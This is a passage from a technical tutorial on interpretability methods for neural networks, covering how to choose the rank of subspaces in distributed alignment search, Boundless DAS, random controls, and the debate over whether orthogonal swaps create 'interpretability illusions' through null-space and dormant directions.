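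However, an orthogonal projection preserves the distance between two points only if they don't differ in the removed directions. In the two-neuron example, (1, 2) and (−1, 0) belong to the same class and are 2.83 apart. LEACE keeps that distance, while the orthogonal eraser shortens it to 2. For (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which belong to different classes, the orthogonal eraser keeps the distance of 2, while LEACE stretches it to 2.83. An orthogonal projection never stretches distances, but it doesn't necessarily change them less overall. In this example, the orthogonal eraser also changes the activations more than LEACE does, with twice the mean squared change.

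## Choosing or learning the rank

The number of classes limits the rank of a projector estimated from class means, but DAS can train a subspace of any dimension k from 1 to d. A larger k usually makes the training pairs easier to fit, so training accuracy is a poor guide to the rank. A better approach is to work out how many dimensions the variable should need, then measure how accuracy on new pairs changes with k.

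### How many dimensions a variable needs

Suppose a variable has m possible values, and the network stores value i by adding a vector μ_i to the rest of the activation. Changing value j to value i means adding μ_i − μ_j, which equals (μ_i − μ_1) − (μ_j − μ_1). Every possible change is therefore a combination of the m − 1 vectors μ_2 − μ_1, …, μ_m − μ_1, so the changes span at most m − 1 dimensions. For an exact swap, the projection's range must contain this span, and this is sufficient if its kernel contains the directions of all the other variables. A carry has two values, so one dimension should be enough, and the month of the year needs at most 11.

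The variable may need far fewer dimensions. If the twelve months lie evenly on a circle, their differences span only two dimensions, but one dimension is too few. Suppose December is at (1, 0) and March is a quarter turn away at (0, 1). Replacing both of December's coordinates with March's gives March. Replacing only the first gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which represents no month. Replacing only the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, halfway between the directions of January and February.

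A network may also use several circles at once. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers, months and hours using features that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 units, and that for ordinary addition it also uses periods of 20, 50 and 100. Each period takes two dimensions, one for a sine and one for a cosine, except period 2, which needs only the cosine because its sine is zero at every whole number. Periods 2, 5 and 10 therefore take five dimensions, and all six periods take 11.

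Later layers may use only part of what an activation contains. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. The activations for different numbers lay along a curve, which takes more than one dimension to describe. Yet swapping the component along a single direction of the 3,584-dimensional activation gave the predicted answer on 94% of held-out pairs of two-digit numbers. Where the model brought the two numbers together, one direction was enough for each number, and swapping the components in the plane spanned by these two directions worked about as well as copying the entire activation one layer later.

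The required rank can also exceed m − 1 if the network stores the same value differently in different contexts. For example, a carry into the tens column might have a different direction from a carry into the hundreds column. Each carry has two values, but a subspace that works for both columns would need two dimensions.

### When a subspace is too large to localise anything

If the range of P contains the difference δ = h_s − h_b, then Pδ = δ and the swap gives h' = h_b + δ = h_s. The swap is then whole-activation patching for that pair, whether P is orthogonal or oblique. For an orthogonal projector, the share of the difference's squared length that the swap moves, ‖Pδ‖²/‖δ‖², measures how close it comes to this. In the three-neuron example, δ = (7, 1, −4) has squared length 66:

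| Subspace | Rank | Squared length moved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 25 | 38% |
| v and the third neuron | 2 | 41 | 62% |
| First two neurons | 2 | 50 | 76% |
| All three neurons | 3 | 66 | 100% |

When two d-dimensional activations differ, the part of the difference in a random k-dimensional subspace accounts for k/d of its squared length on average. A chosen subspace can account for much more, because the differences in a dataset often occupy only a small part of the space.

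A set of n inputs gives n activations at a site, and the differences between them span at most n − 1 dimensions. The weekday task of Feucht and colleagues combines 7 days with 14 offsets, giving 98 prompts, so a 97-dimensional subspace could contain every difference between their activations. Replacing one prompt's component in that subspace with another's would then copy the whole activation, even though the subspace has only 2.4% of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. The largest subspace they tried on this task had 8 dimensions, well below this limit.

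Whether IIA can reveal that a subspace is too large depends on the test pairs. If base and source differ only in the target variable, copying the whole activation gives the predicted answer, so a subspace can't score lower for being too large. The addition example from the first section avoids this problem, because moving only the carry should give 81 and copying the whole activation gives 29. The problem does affect the answer variable in the MIB benchmark, because the predicted output is the source's own correct answer. A high score for its large DAS subspaces is therefore weak evidence that they isolate the answer.

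Whole-activation patching is still a useful reference, but it isn't an upper bound. Hindupur and colleagues report that low-rank patches can score higher than a full patch at the same site, which may also carry information that disrupts the predicted answer. In one of their pairs, the source asks for the larger of 71 and 89, and the base asks for the larger of 71 and 52. Qwen stores which position holds the larger number, so copying this information should make it choose the second number in the base, 52. But copying the entire activation at the second number's last token produced 59, with the 5 from the base's 52 and the 9 from the source's 89. Their IIA scores only the first digit, so 59 counts as a success, an error that scoring the complete number would reveal.

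### Counting the free parameters

The rank also determines how many numbers a search can adjust. An orthogonal projection has k(d − k) free parameters: the dk entries of Q, minus k(k + 1)/2 for the condition QᵀQ = I and k(k − 1)/2 for rotations within the subspace. An oblique projection has twice as many, because its kernel takes another k(d − k). For d = 4,096:

| Rank k | Orthogonal projection | Oblique projection |
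|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,095 | 8,190 |
| 2 | 8,188 | 16,376 |
| 8 | 32,704 | 65,408 |
| 16 | 65,280 | 130,560 |
| 128 | 507,904 | 1,015,808 |
| 2,048 | 4,194,304 | 8,388,608 |
| 4,088 | 32,704 | 65,408 |
| 4,096 | 0 | 0 |

The count peaks at half of the dimensions and then falls, because choosing which 4,088 of 4,096 dimensions to replace is the same as choosing which 8 to keep. A small count at high rank isn't reassuring, because the swap is then close to patching the whole activation.

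Even one direction can overfit. If the differences δ_1, …, δ_n are linearly independent, then for any list of n readings, even random labels, some vector b makes bᵀδ_1, …, bᵀδ_n match the list. When Hindupur and colleagues ran a search with 16 training examples, they reached an IIA of 1.000 on those examples but only 0.688 on new ones, so they used 128 examples instead.

They also checked whether a second training run found the same direction. For two-digit numbers, the two directions had a cosine of 0.99 and the same held-out IIA. For three-digit numbers, the cosine was 0.82 and the IIAs were 0.86 and 0.80. The overlap, measured by the trace of P₁P₂, equals the squared cosine at rank one, so it was 0.98 for two-digit numbers and 0.67 for three-digit numbers. Two searches can therefore reach similar accuracy with noticeably different subspaces, even at rank one.

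### Why training accuracy favours a larger rank

A search can often enlarge a subspace without changing any training swap. Suppose the training differences span D dimensions and the current subspace has k dimensions. If k + D is less than d, there is a unit vector u perpendicular to both the training differences and the current subspace. Adding u to the subspace changes the projector from P to P + uuᵀ, but uᵀδ = 0 for every training difference δ, so every patched training activation stays the same.

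So the best achievable training accuracy can't decrease when k rises by one, as long as such a vector exists. With 1,024 training pairs and 4,096 dimensions, this holds at least up to a rank of 3,072. Actual training can still do worse at a higher rank, since gradient descent may not find the best subspace. The added direction can also do harm on new pairs, because their differences may have a component along u, which the swap would copy from the source whatever it encodes.

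Choosing k therefore requires pairs not used in training. In a sweep, the experimenter trains a separate subspace for each candidate rank, ideally from several random starting points, and compares them on a tuning set. A third set, the test set, is used only once, to measure the final accuracy. Choosing the rank on the test set would make the result look too good, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. Pairs that share a prompt aren't fully independent, so it is safer to keep each prompt in a single set.

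Feucht and colleagues tried ranks up to 8 or 16, depending on the task, and reported the one with the highest test IIA. This was usually the largest rank they tried, so their figures of 8 and 16 depend partly on where the sweep stopped and aren't evidence that the variables need that many dimensions. Their conclusion about layer 18 is less sensitive to choosing the rank by test IIA, because the drop in IIA there was far larger than that choice is likely to produce.

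### Learning the rank with Boundless DAS

Trying every rank is impractical for large networks. An activation of 1,024 numbers would require 1,024 separate searches, so experimenters usually try only a few ranks and may miss the right one. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the rank along with the rotation.

The method orders the rotated coordinates from 1 to d and assigns each variable an interval between two movable boundaries. Coordinate i of variable j gets the weight

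m_i = σ((i − b_j)/β) · σ((b_{j+1} − i)/β),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid function, b_j and b_{j+1} are the boundaries, and β is a temperature that controls how sharp they are. The weight is close to 1 well inside the interval and close to 0 well outside it. Training uses the DAS formula, h' = h_b + RᵀSR(h_s − h_b), but with these weights on the diagonal of S instead of ones and zeros.

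Gradient descent can adjust the boundaries of a soft mask because a small shift in a boundary slightly changes several of the mask's weights, and therefore the loss. If the mask is sharp, such a shift usually doesn't change which coordinates are selected, so the gradient doesn't indicate which way to move the boundary.

For example, take one variable with an upper boundary at 2.5, and ignore the lower boundary:

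| Rotated coordinate | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0 |

Training gradually lowers β, a procedure called annealing, so the weights move towards 0 and 1. For evaluation, Wu and colleagues round them to exactly 0 or 1.

Before this rounding, the matrix P = RᵀSR is not a projector. Since RRᵀ = I, its square is RᵀS²R, which equals P only if every weight is 0 or 1. In the example at β = 1, suppose coordinate 2 is 2.2 in the base and 7.2 in the source. A weight of 0.62 changes the base's value to 5.3, and repeating the swap with the same source changes it to 6.5. With a projector, the second swap would have no effect.

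The sum of the diagonal entries is 2 at both temperatures, so it doesn't reveal that the swap at β = 1 fully replaces no coordinate. A better check is the sum of m_i(1 − m_i), which is zero only for a projector. It is 0.77 at β = 1 and 0.01 at β = 0.1. If this sum is still large at the end of training, rounding may noticeably change the intervention, so accuracy measured with the soft mask is weak evidence about the final subspace.

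Annealing also affects which rank the method finds. The derivative of a weight m_i with respect to the upper boundary is m_i(1 − m_i)/β, which is tiny when the coordinate's distance from the boundary is many times β. At a low temperature β, therefore, only the coordinates next to the boundary affect how it moves. If β falls too quickly, the boundary can get stuck near its starting position.

The objective that Wu and colleagues give does not favour small subspaces either, because it contains only the cross-entropy between the network's output and the predicted output, with no penalty on the width of the interval. As shown above, extra dimensions may not increase this loss on the training pairs. The learned rank therefore fits the training pairs but is not necessarily the smallest that does. A penalty on the width would favour smaller subspaces, but the experimenter would then have to decide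 how much accuracy to give up for each dimension removed.

### The Alpaca experiment

Wu and colleagues developed the method to study Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model two amounts and an item's price, and asked it to say yes only if the price was between the two amounts. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

They compared four algorithms that all solve the task. One stores whether the price is above the lower limit as a variable, and another stores a separate variable for each limit. A third uses the midpoint of the price range, and the fourth treats the whole range as a single variable. The search covered seven layers and several token positions, with a rotation matrix of 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million entries. When an algorithm had two variables, their subspaces had to be the same size.

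The two algorithms that check the limits reached an IIA at or above the model's task accuracy of 0.85. The other two peaked at about 0.72. Random rotations gave about 0.50 for the limit-checking algorithms and 0.60 for the others, so the difference isn't due to easier tests for the limit checks. The comparison is more informative than one high score because all four algorithms were tested with the same kind of search. But the figures are again the best of three random seeds.

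Trinley and colleagues also used Boundless DAS in their 2026 study of pronouns.

### Large learned subspaces with low accuracy

A learned rank can be very large even when the intervention fails. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applies Boundless DAS to the carry in four-digit addition. The experiment used Olmo-3-7B-Instruct at two stages, after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and after later reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its working before giving the answer.

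In each pair of problems, the carry into the tens or hundreds column was 0 in one problem and 1 in the other. Changing the carry should have changed only one digit of the answer. The dataset had 1,024 training pairs, 256 tuning pairs and 64 held-out pairs. Dalton used candidate interventions to screen four layers and two token locations, then compared three random seeds at the selected site. For both models, the selected site was layer 7, just before the calculation for the target column.

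| Measure | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions swapped, of 4,096 | 2,137 | 2,102 |
| Predicted answer on tuning pairs | 3.1% | 9.4% |
| Predicted answer on held-out pairs | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Target digit changed | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| All other digits preserved | 62.5% | 90.3% |

The held-out accuracies correspond to 1 and 8 successes in 64 pairs. The scores on the tuning pairs were similarly low, so overfitting to those pairs doesn't explain the poor held-out results.

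A carry has only two values, so in the simple additive picture it needs one dimension per context. The learned subspaces were about a thousand times larger. At rank 2,137, an orthogonal projection has about 4.2 million free parameters, or roughly 4,000 for each training pair. These ranks are weak evidence that the carry occupies half the activation, because neither intervention reliably transferred the carry. The ranks would also be about half the activation's dimension if the boundary started near the middle and hardly moved during training.

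Dalton did no better by replacing the complete activations of eight tokens at layer 27, which never produced the full predicted answer on 64 other pairs. The site and token span came from a separate screen, so the experiment doesn't directly test a higher rank at layer 7, but it gives little reason to think that more dimensions would have solved the problem. Linear probes at the end of the prompt identified the incoming carry correctly 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Dalton suggests that the carry may be spread over several tokens or layers, or stored nonlinearly, but the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities from a poor intervention site, a failed optimisation or a wrong hypothesis about the algorithm.

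### Comparing one, eight and sixteen dimensions

*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* compared much smaller ranks, with controls. Qwen3-8B can reason at length before answering or answer without a separate reasoning stage. Reinforcement learning in the mode without that stage had raised its accuracy on competition math problems from 0.189 to 0.411, and the experiment tested how much of this gain depended on directions that separate the two modes.

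At each layer, the researchers took the average difference between the modes as the first direction. They added seven perpendicular directions that captured most of the remaining variation in the differences between individual tokens. They then swapped the part of the activation in this subspace between the original and the retrained model while one of them generated an answer. The swap covered every token and 35 of the 36 layers, so a rank of 8 means 8 dimensions at each of these layers.

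| Subspace | Rank | Share of the gain removed from the retrained model | Share of the gain transferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference only | 1 | 22% | – |
| Mode difference | 8 | 75% | 50% |
| Mode difference | 16 | – | 60% |
| Principal components | 8 | 22% | 25% |
| Random | 8 | −3% | 10% |

The single direction removed as much of the gain as eight principal components. Adding the other seven mode directions removed far more. The researchers fixed the rank and the layers before seeing any test results, so they couldn't have chosen a rank of eight for its test score.

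The evidence that 16 dimensions work better than 8 is much weaker. Each condition had 180 responses (two for each of 90 problems). The increase from 50% to 60% corresponds to a rise in accuracy from 0.300 to 0.322, or four more correct responses. The standard error of each accuracy is about 0.034 if the responses are independent, so the difference could easily be chance. The experiment also had no 16-dimensional random control. The results suggest that more than one dimension matters, but they don't show whether accuracy has levelled off at 8.

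Choosing the rank by explained variance, the usual practice with principal components, can mislead when a few tokens have extremely large activations, as they did in this experiment. Without corrections, the leading direction of the differences came from a single outlier token. It accounted for 99.8% of the differences' total squared length, so an experimenter might have concluded that one dimension was enough, even though the direction's cosine with the average difference was only 0.31. To correct for the outliers, the researchers dropped the first four response tokens and scaled every difference to unit length before computing the directions.

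### When random subspaces do more damage

Random subspaces aren't always harmless, especially in small networks. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets. A probe could partly recover the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs. To test whether the network used this information, they removed the probe's directions from its 64-dimensional activations and measured the change in accuracy on distant pairs of brackets. The change is in proportions, so −0.5 means a fall of 50 percentage points:

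| Rank removed | Probe subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |
| 64 | −0.931 | −0.959 |

This is an ablation, h' = h − Ph, which sets the selected component to zero instead of replacing it with the source's, so the results aren't swap accuracies. But they show why a result at a given rank needs a control of the same rank. Removing 16 probe dimensions lowered accuracy by about 32 points on average, while removing 16 random ones lowered it by about 63. Without that control, the 32-point drop would look like evidence that the network uses the probe dimensions.

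On average, a random 8-dimensional subspace contains one eighth of the squared length of a 64-dimensional activation and 0.2% of the squared length of a 4,096-dimensional one. A random control of the same rank can therefore be severe in one network and very mild in another.

At rank 64, the projector is the identity, so both methods set the entire activation to zero. The gap of 0.028 between them is noise, as Sharma and colleagues point out. The averages at ranks 16 and 32 are also uncertain, because the probe results have standard deviations of about 0.45. The comparison is clearest at ranks 2 to 8, where removing the probe subspace has almost no effect.

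Even there, the result applies only to the residual stream. When Sharma and colleagues removed matching directions from the attention layer's queries and keys, attention to the correct opening bracket fell sharply. At 8 dimensions, it fell by an average of 0.778 from a normal level close to 1. The network may therefore use these directions to compute attention, even though removing them from the residual stream does little harm.

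### When to stop increasing the rank

A reasonable rule is to choose the smallest rank at which held-out accuracy levels off and is clearly higher than for random subspaces of the same rank. Ranks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are usually enough for the first sweep, followed by a finer search around the rank where accuracy levels off. The comparison should use several random subspaces at each rank, because a single one may do unusually well or badly.

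"Levels off" needs a definition before the experiment. One option is to accept the smallest rank whose accuracy is within one standard error of the best. For an accuracy a on n independent pairs, the standard error is approximately √(a(1 − a)/n). The following numbers are invented, for a tuning set of 400 pairs and an activation with 4,096 dimensions:

| Rank | Trained subspace | Average random subspace |
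|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| 2,048 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

The best accuracy is 0.91, with a standard error of 0.014. The cutoff is one standard error lower, at about 0.896, so the rule selects rank 4. The trained subspace is just as accurate at rank 2,048, but more than half of that accuracy can be reached without training. With only 64 pairs, the standard error would be 0.036 and the cutoff 0.874. Rank 2 would still fall below the cutoff by one or two pairs, so a slightly different sample could change the choice. Testing all ranks on the same pairs allows them to be compared pair by pair, which is usually more precise.

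The random control accounts for the size of the subspace but not for the accuracy that training can add by finding unrelated directions that happen to work together. The test pairs should also differ in variables that the swap is not meant to change, since otherwise patching the whole activation could pass the test.

If accuracy is still rising at the largest rank tested, the sweep hasn't determined the variable's dimension, and the experimenter should report the whole curve instead of that rank. If accuracy levels off only at a rank far above m − 1, the network may store the variable differently in different contexts. The experimenter can test this by training a separate subspace for each context and checking whether the required rank falls. If it doesn't, the extra dimensions may be carrying other information from the source.

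## Orthogonal swaps that work through directions the model does not use

Held-out pairs and random controls catch many bad projections, but a swap can pass both checks and still change the output through a route the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can happen with a single direction and an orthogonal projection. They call it an interpretability illusion, but some of the researchers behind DAS reject that label.

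### How two directions without an effect can combine

A swap along a unit vector v changes the output only if the base and source differ along v and later layers respond to changes along v. Both can be true even when the base and source differ along one component of v and later layers respond to another.

Let n and d be perpendicular unit vectors. Activations vary along n, but this variation does not affect later layers. A change along d would affect later layers, but activations have the same value along d on every ordinary input. Swapping activations along n alone or d alone therefore has no effect. Makelov and colleagues call n causally disconnected and d dormant.

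Now take v = (n + d)/√2, and let δ = h_s − h_b as before. Since dᵀδ = 0, the swap adds

(vᵀδ)v = ½(nᵀδ)n + ½(nᵀδ)d.

Later layers are unaffected by the first term, but the second term moves the activation along d by half of the difference along n. As a result, variation along n that previously had no effect now affects later layers.

If v mixes the two parts in other proportions, v = n cos α + d sin α, the change along d is cos α sin α times nᵀδ. The factor cos α sin α is largest at α = 45°, where it equals one half. The strongest direction of this kind is therefore an equal mixture of n and d, so training for a large effect should tend towards it.

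Transformers have many directions like n in their feed-forward sublayers (MLPs). An MLP expands the residual stream vector into a longer list of neuron activations, then multiplies this list by a matrix W_out to return to the original size. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP has 3,072 neurons and its output has 768 entries, so W_out maps at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activation space to zero. These dimensions form the null space of W_out, and changing the activations within it can't affect anything later in the network.

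### Four directions that give the same output

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the argument with a network that has one input, three hidden units and one output. For an input x, the hidden activation is h = xu with u = (1, 0, 1), so h = (x, 0, x). The output is wᵀh with w = (0, 2, 1), which equals x. The first unit varies with x but has an output weight of zero, the second has an output weight of 2 but is always zero, and the third carries x to the output.

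A swap of the variable x should change the output from the base's x to the source's x'. Consider any rank-one swap that reads with b and writes along a, with bᵀa = 1. It gives the output

x + (x' − x)(bᵀu)(wᵀa),

which equals x' for every pair exactly when (bᵀu)(wᵀa) = 1. For an orthogonal swap, a and b are the same unit vector v. With x = 1 and x' = 5, four different directions succeed:

| Direction v | vᵀu | wᵀv | Patched activation | Output |
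|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third unit, e₃ = (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Data direction, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Output-weight direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5 | 0.45 | 2.24 | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 5 |

In the second row, the third unit keeps its base value of 1. The whole change in the output comes from the second unit, which no ordinary input activates. Swapping along the output-weight direction also changes the output mostly through that unit, which contributes 3.2 of the 4-point rise. Swapping along the data direction is the same as patching the whole activation, because the difference between any two activations lies along that direction.

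The condition excludes some directions, such as (0, 1, 1)/√2, which overshoots and gives an output of 7. But any direction (v₁, v₂, v₃) works if (v₁ − v₂)² = v₃(v₁ + 2v₂), and this equation has infinitely many solutions, such as (1, 4, 1). They all have an IIA of 100%, so the output alone can't show which one the network uses.

Comparing the patched activations with ordinary ones gives no reason to prefer e₃ either. The first and third units are equal on every input, so neither (1, 0, 5) nor (3, 2, 1) can occur in an ordinary run. Only patching along the data direction produces an activation that can occur without patching.

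Even the description of e₃ as the direction that carries x depends on the choice of basis. Makelov and colleagues rotate the hidden layer to a basis made of

- d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2,
- d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6,
- d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3.

In these coordinates, the activation is (0.71x, −1.22x, 0) and the output weights are (1.41, 0, 1.73). The supposedly misleading direction, d₁, carries x to the output, while d₂ is disconnected and d₃ is dormant. The third unit, e₃ = −0.82d₂ + 0.58d₃, mixes the disconnected direction with the dormant one.

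Makelov and colleagues accept this point for the small network, but argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the neurons of an MLP with the residual stream. They consider such a mixture a poor unit of explanation, because attention heads and MLPs have tended to do different jobs in the tasks researchers have analysed.

### The row-space test

For an MLP, the null space of W_out is known exactly, which allows a direct test of whether a swap's effect depends on it. Any direction v in the space of neuron activations is the sum of v_null, its orthogonal projection onto the null space, and v_row, which is perpendicular to the null space and so lies in the row space of W_out. The experimenter rescales v_row to unit length and swaps along it alone. If v worked by joining a disconnected part to a dormant one, the effect should largely disappear.

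The algebra shows when that happens. Swapping along v changes the MLP's output by W_out v_row(vᵀδ). Swapping along the rescaled v_row changes it in the same direction, and the ratio of the second change to the first is

v_rowᵀδ / (‖v_row‖² vᵀδ).

This is 0 if the activations don't vary along v_row. It is 1 if δ is parallel to v, however much of v lies in the null space. A direction can therefore have a large null-space part and still pass the test.

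### The name task in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in a trained model, using the GPT-2 Small task from the MIB comparison in which a sentence mentions Mary once and John twice. The correct completion is Mary, the name that appears only once. Other researchers had already found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about the position of the repeated name, which heads in layers 9 to 11 use to attend to the other name and copy it.

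The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but the earlier work found that it contributes little to the task. This makes it a good place to check whether DAS finds a variable where there shouldn't be one. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the MLP's neuron activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. The test sentences used a template, names, objects and places that did not appear in training.

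Each test pair contained the same two names in opposite orders. A successful swap of name position should make the model choose the repeated name, which is the wrong answer for the base sentence. The main measure is based on the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one:

fall in logit difference = 1 − (difference after the swap) / (difference before the swap).

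A fall of 0% means no effect, and a fall above 100% means the model now ranks the repeated name higher. The second measure is the share of answers that flip to the repeated name.

| What the swap replaces | Fall in logit difference | Flipped answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
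| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Replacing the whole MLP activation made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, while replacing one direction within it removed almost half of the logit difference. These results are consistent because whole-activation patching changes the null-space and row-space parts together and never turns variation in one into a change in the other.

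The learned direction fits the predicted mixture well. Its null-space and row-space parts have nearly equal lengths, about 0.65 and 0.75. The null-space part also separated the two name orders much more clearly than the row-space part did. If the logit difference responds linearly, differences along the row-space part account for only about 8 points of the 46.7-point fall (0.75² × 13.5). The other 39 points come from differences that W_out normally discards.

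Makelov and colleagues also measured what the MLP added to the residual stream along a direction that strongly influences the name-copying heads. Without a swap, this contribution hardly depended on the order of the names. After the swap, it depended strongly on their order, and in the opposite direction, so the swap had made the MLP send a signal that it normally doesn't send.

The row-space test is less exact in the residual stream. After layer 8, no direction lies in the null space of every later component, so Makelov and colleagues used the query matrices of three name-copying heads instead. Together, these matrices have a row space of 192 dimensions out of 768. A random unit vector would have about half its length in this row space, whereas the learned direction has 91%. The null-space part still lowers the logit difference by 13.9%, presumably because other components use some of it.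 But removing that part hardly weakens the swap, unlike in the MLP.

Other evidence supports the residual stream direction. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive is about 0.78, far above the typical value for random vectors. Only the attention heads known to write the position signal contributed differently to this direction for the two name orders.

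### Extending the test to higher ranks

A subspace of any rank can contain the same kind of mixture, because adding directions along which the base and source activations are equal doesn't change a swap.

The test needs a small change at higher rank. The experimenter splits every basis vector into its null-space and row-space parts, then swaps the span of all these parts, which contains the original subspace. For a single direction, this span is the plane spanned by n and d, and swapping it adds (nᵀδ)n + (dᵀδ)d. The second term is zero if d is dormant, so the effect disappears even though the swap covers more dimensions.

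Makelov and colleagues trained 100-dimensional subspaces at the same two sites and expanded each to 200 dimensions in this way:

| Site | Measure | 100 dimensions | Expanded to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, layer 8 | Fall in logit difference | 62% | 17% |
| MLP, layer 8 | Flipped answers | 13% | 2% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | Fall in logit difference | 190% | 200% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | Flipped answers | 89% | 86% |

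The outcome of this test doesn't depend on the basis chosen for the subspace, because projecting any basis onto the null space or the row space gives vectors that span the subspace's projection.

### Why an unused MLP can contain such a direction

Suppose one component writes a variable to the residual stream, a later one reads it, and an MLP between them plays no role. Makelov and colleagues argue that such an MLP will usually contain both directions in the mixture.

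The dormant part exists because W_out has full rank in practice. For any residual stream direction r that later layers use, some combination of neurons would therefore produce r at the output. One such combination is W_out⁺r, where W_out⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_out. The disconnected part exists because the MLP receives the variable in its input. The nonlinearity distorts this information, but in tests it mostly preserved the separation between two groups of activations. Since three quarters of the dimensions are in the null space of W_out, some direction there is likely to separate the values of the variable.

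This argument does not depend on what the MLP has learned. To check this, they trained DAS on an MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs had the same norm as the real layer's. They left the real MLP in place and added to its output only the change that the swap caused in the random MLP's output. The direction DAS found in the random MLP lowered the logit difference even more than the one in the real MLP. This is strong evidence that DAS can produce an effect at a site that contains no learned mechanism for the task.

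Trained interventions can join unrelated directions in other ways too, as the parasite features of Sutter and colleagues show.

### Changing a recalled fact

The effect was larger in a second experiment, on the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate MLP direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, to make the model give the source's answer. The swaps often succeeded, but replacing the whole MLP activation, or only the row-space part of the direction, had almost no effect. According to the conference version of their paper, the difference between the two activations had a cosine of about 0.9 with the null-space part and about 0.4 with the row-space part.

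These swaps are closely related to a fact-editing method that adds a rank-one matrix to W_out. A swap along v changes the MLP's output at one token by (vᵀδ)W_out v. Adding acᵀ to W_out, with a = (vᵀδ)W_out v and cᵀh_b = 1, has the same effect at that token. Earlier work found that such edits succeed even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues offer the explanation that an edit can use a dormant direction in any of these layers. An edit's success therefore doesn't show where the fact was stored, though this is no objection to using the edit to change the model.

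The experiment is weaker evidence about DAS as researchers normally use it, because each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and tested on the same pair.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the algebra but reject the word "illusion". They think these swaps reveal facts about how the network represents information. Geiger also co-wrote the conference version of Makelov et al.'s paper, which still uses the word "illusion".

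They first object that a useful representation need not avoid the null space. Inputs produce only some of the possible activations, and these need not vary only in directions that later layers use. A faithful direction will therefore usually have a null-space part. This is correct, and the three-unit network is an example, since most of e₃ lies in the null space of w.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the row-space test rejects e₃, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the faithful direction. The row-space part of e₃ is (0, 0.4, 0.2) and the null-space part is (0, −0.4, 0.8). For x = 1 and x' = 5, Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along the row-space part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would classify e₃ as illusory.

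### Checking the 20% figure

The arithmetic is right, but the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a squared length of 0.2, not 1. If P is the product of this vector and its transpose, then P² = 0.2P, so P isn't a projector. This is the one-dimensional case of the earlier error of using non-orthonormal columns. Applying P copies only a fifth of the source's component, which alone accounts for the 20%.

Rescaling the vector to unit length gives (0, 2, 1)/√5, the output-weight direction. Swapping along it gives an output of exactly 5, as the first table shows. The row-space part of e₃ therefore keeps the full effect, and e₃ passes the test.

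In a footnote, Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale both parts. They claim that this makes the illusory effect of e₃ larger, but in this network it removes the effect. The mistake probably comes from their formula for the lost effect, (v_nullᵀδ)(wᵀv_row), which equals 0.8(x' − x) with the original vectors. Rescaling both vectors raises it to 2(x' − x), but the formula then no longer measures the difference between the two swaps, because its derivation requires the two parts to add up to v.

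Correcting the calculation exposes a different weakness. A network with a single output has a one-dimensional row space, so the row-space part of every direction points along w. After rescaling, all directions that have any effect lead to the same swap:

| Direction | Squared length in the row space | Output without rescaling | Output with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₃ | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 5 |
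| Data direction | 0.1 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Output-weight direction | 1.0 | 5 | 5 |

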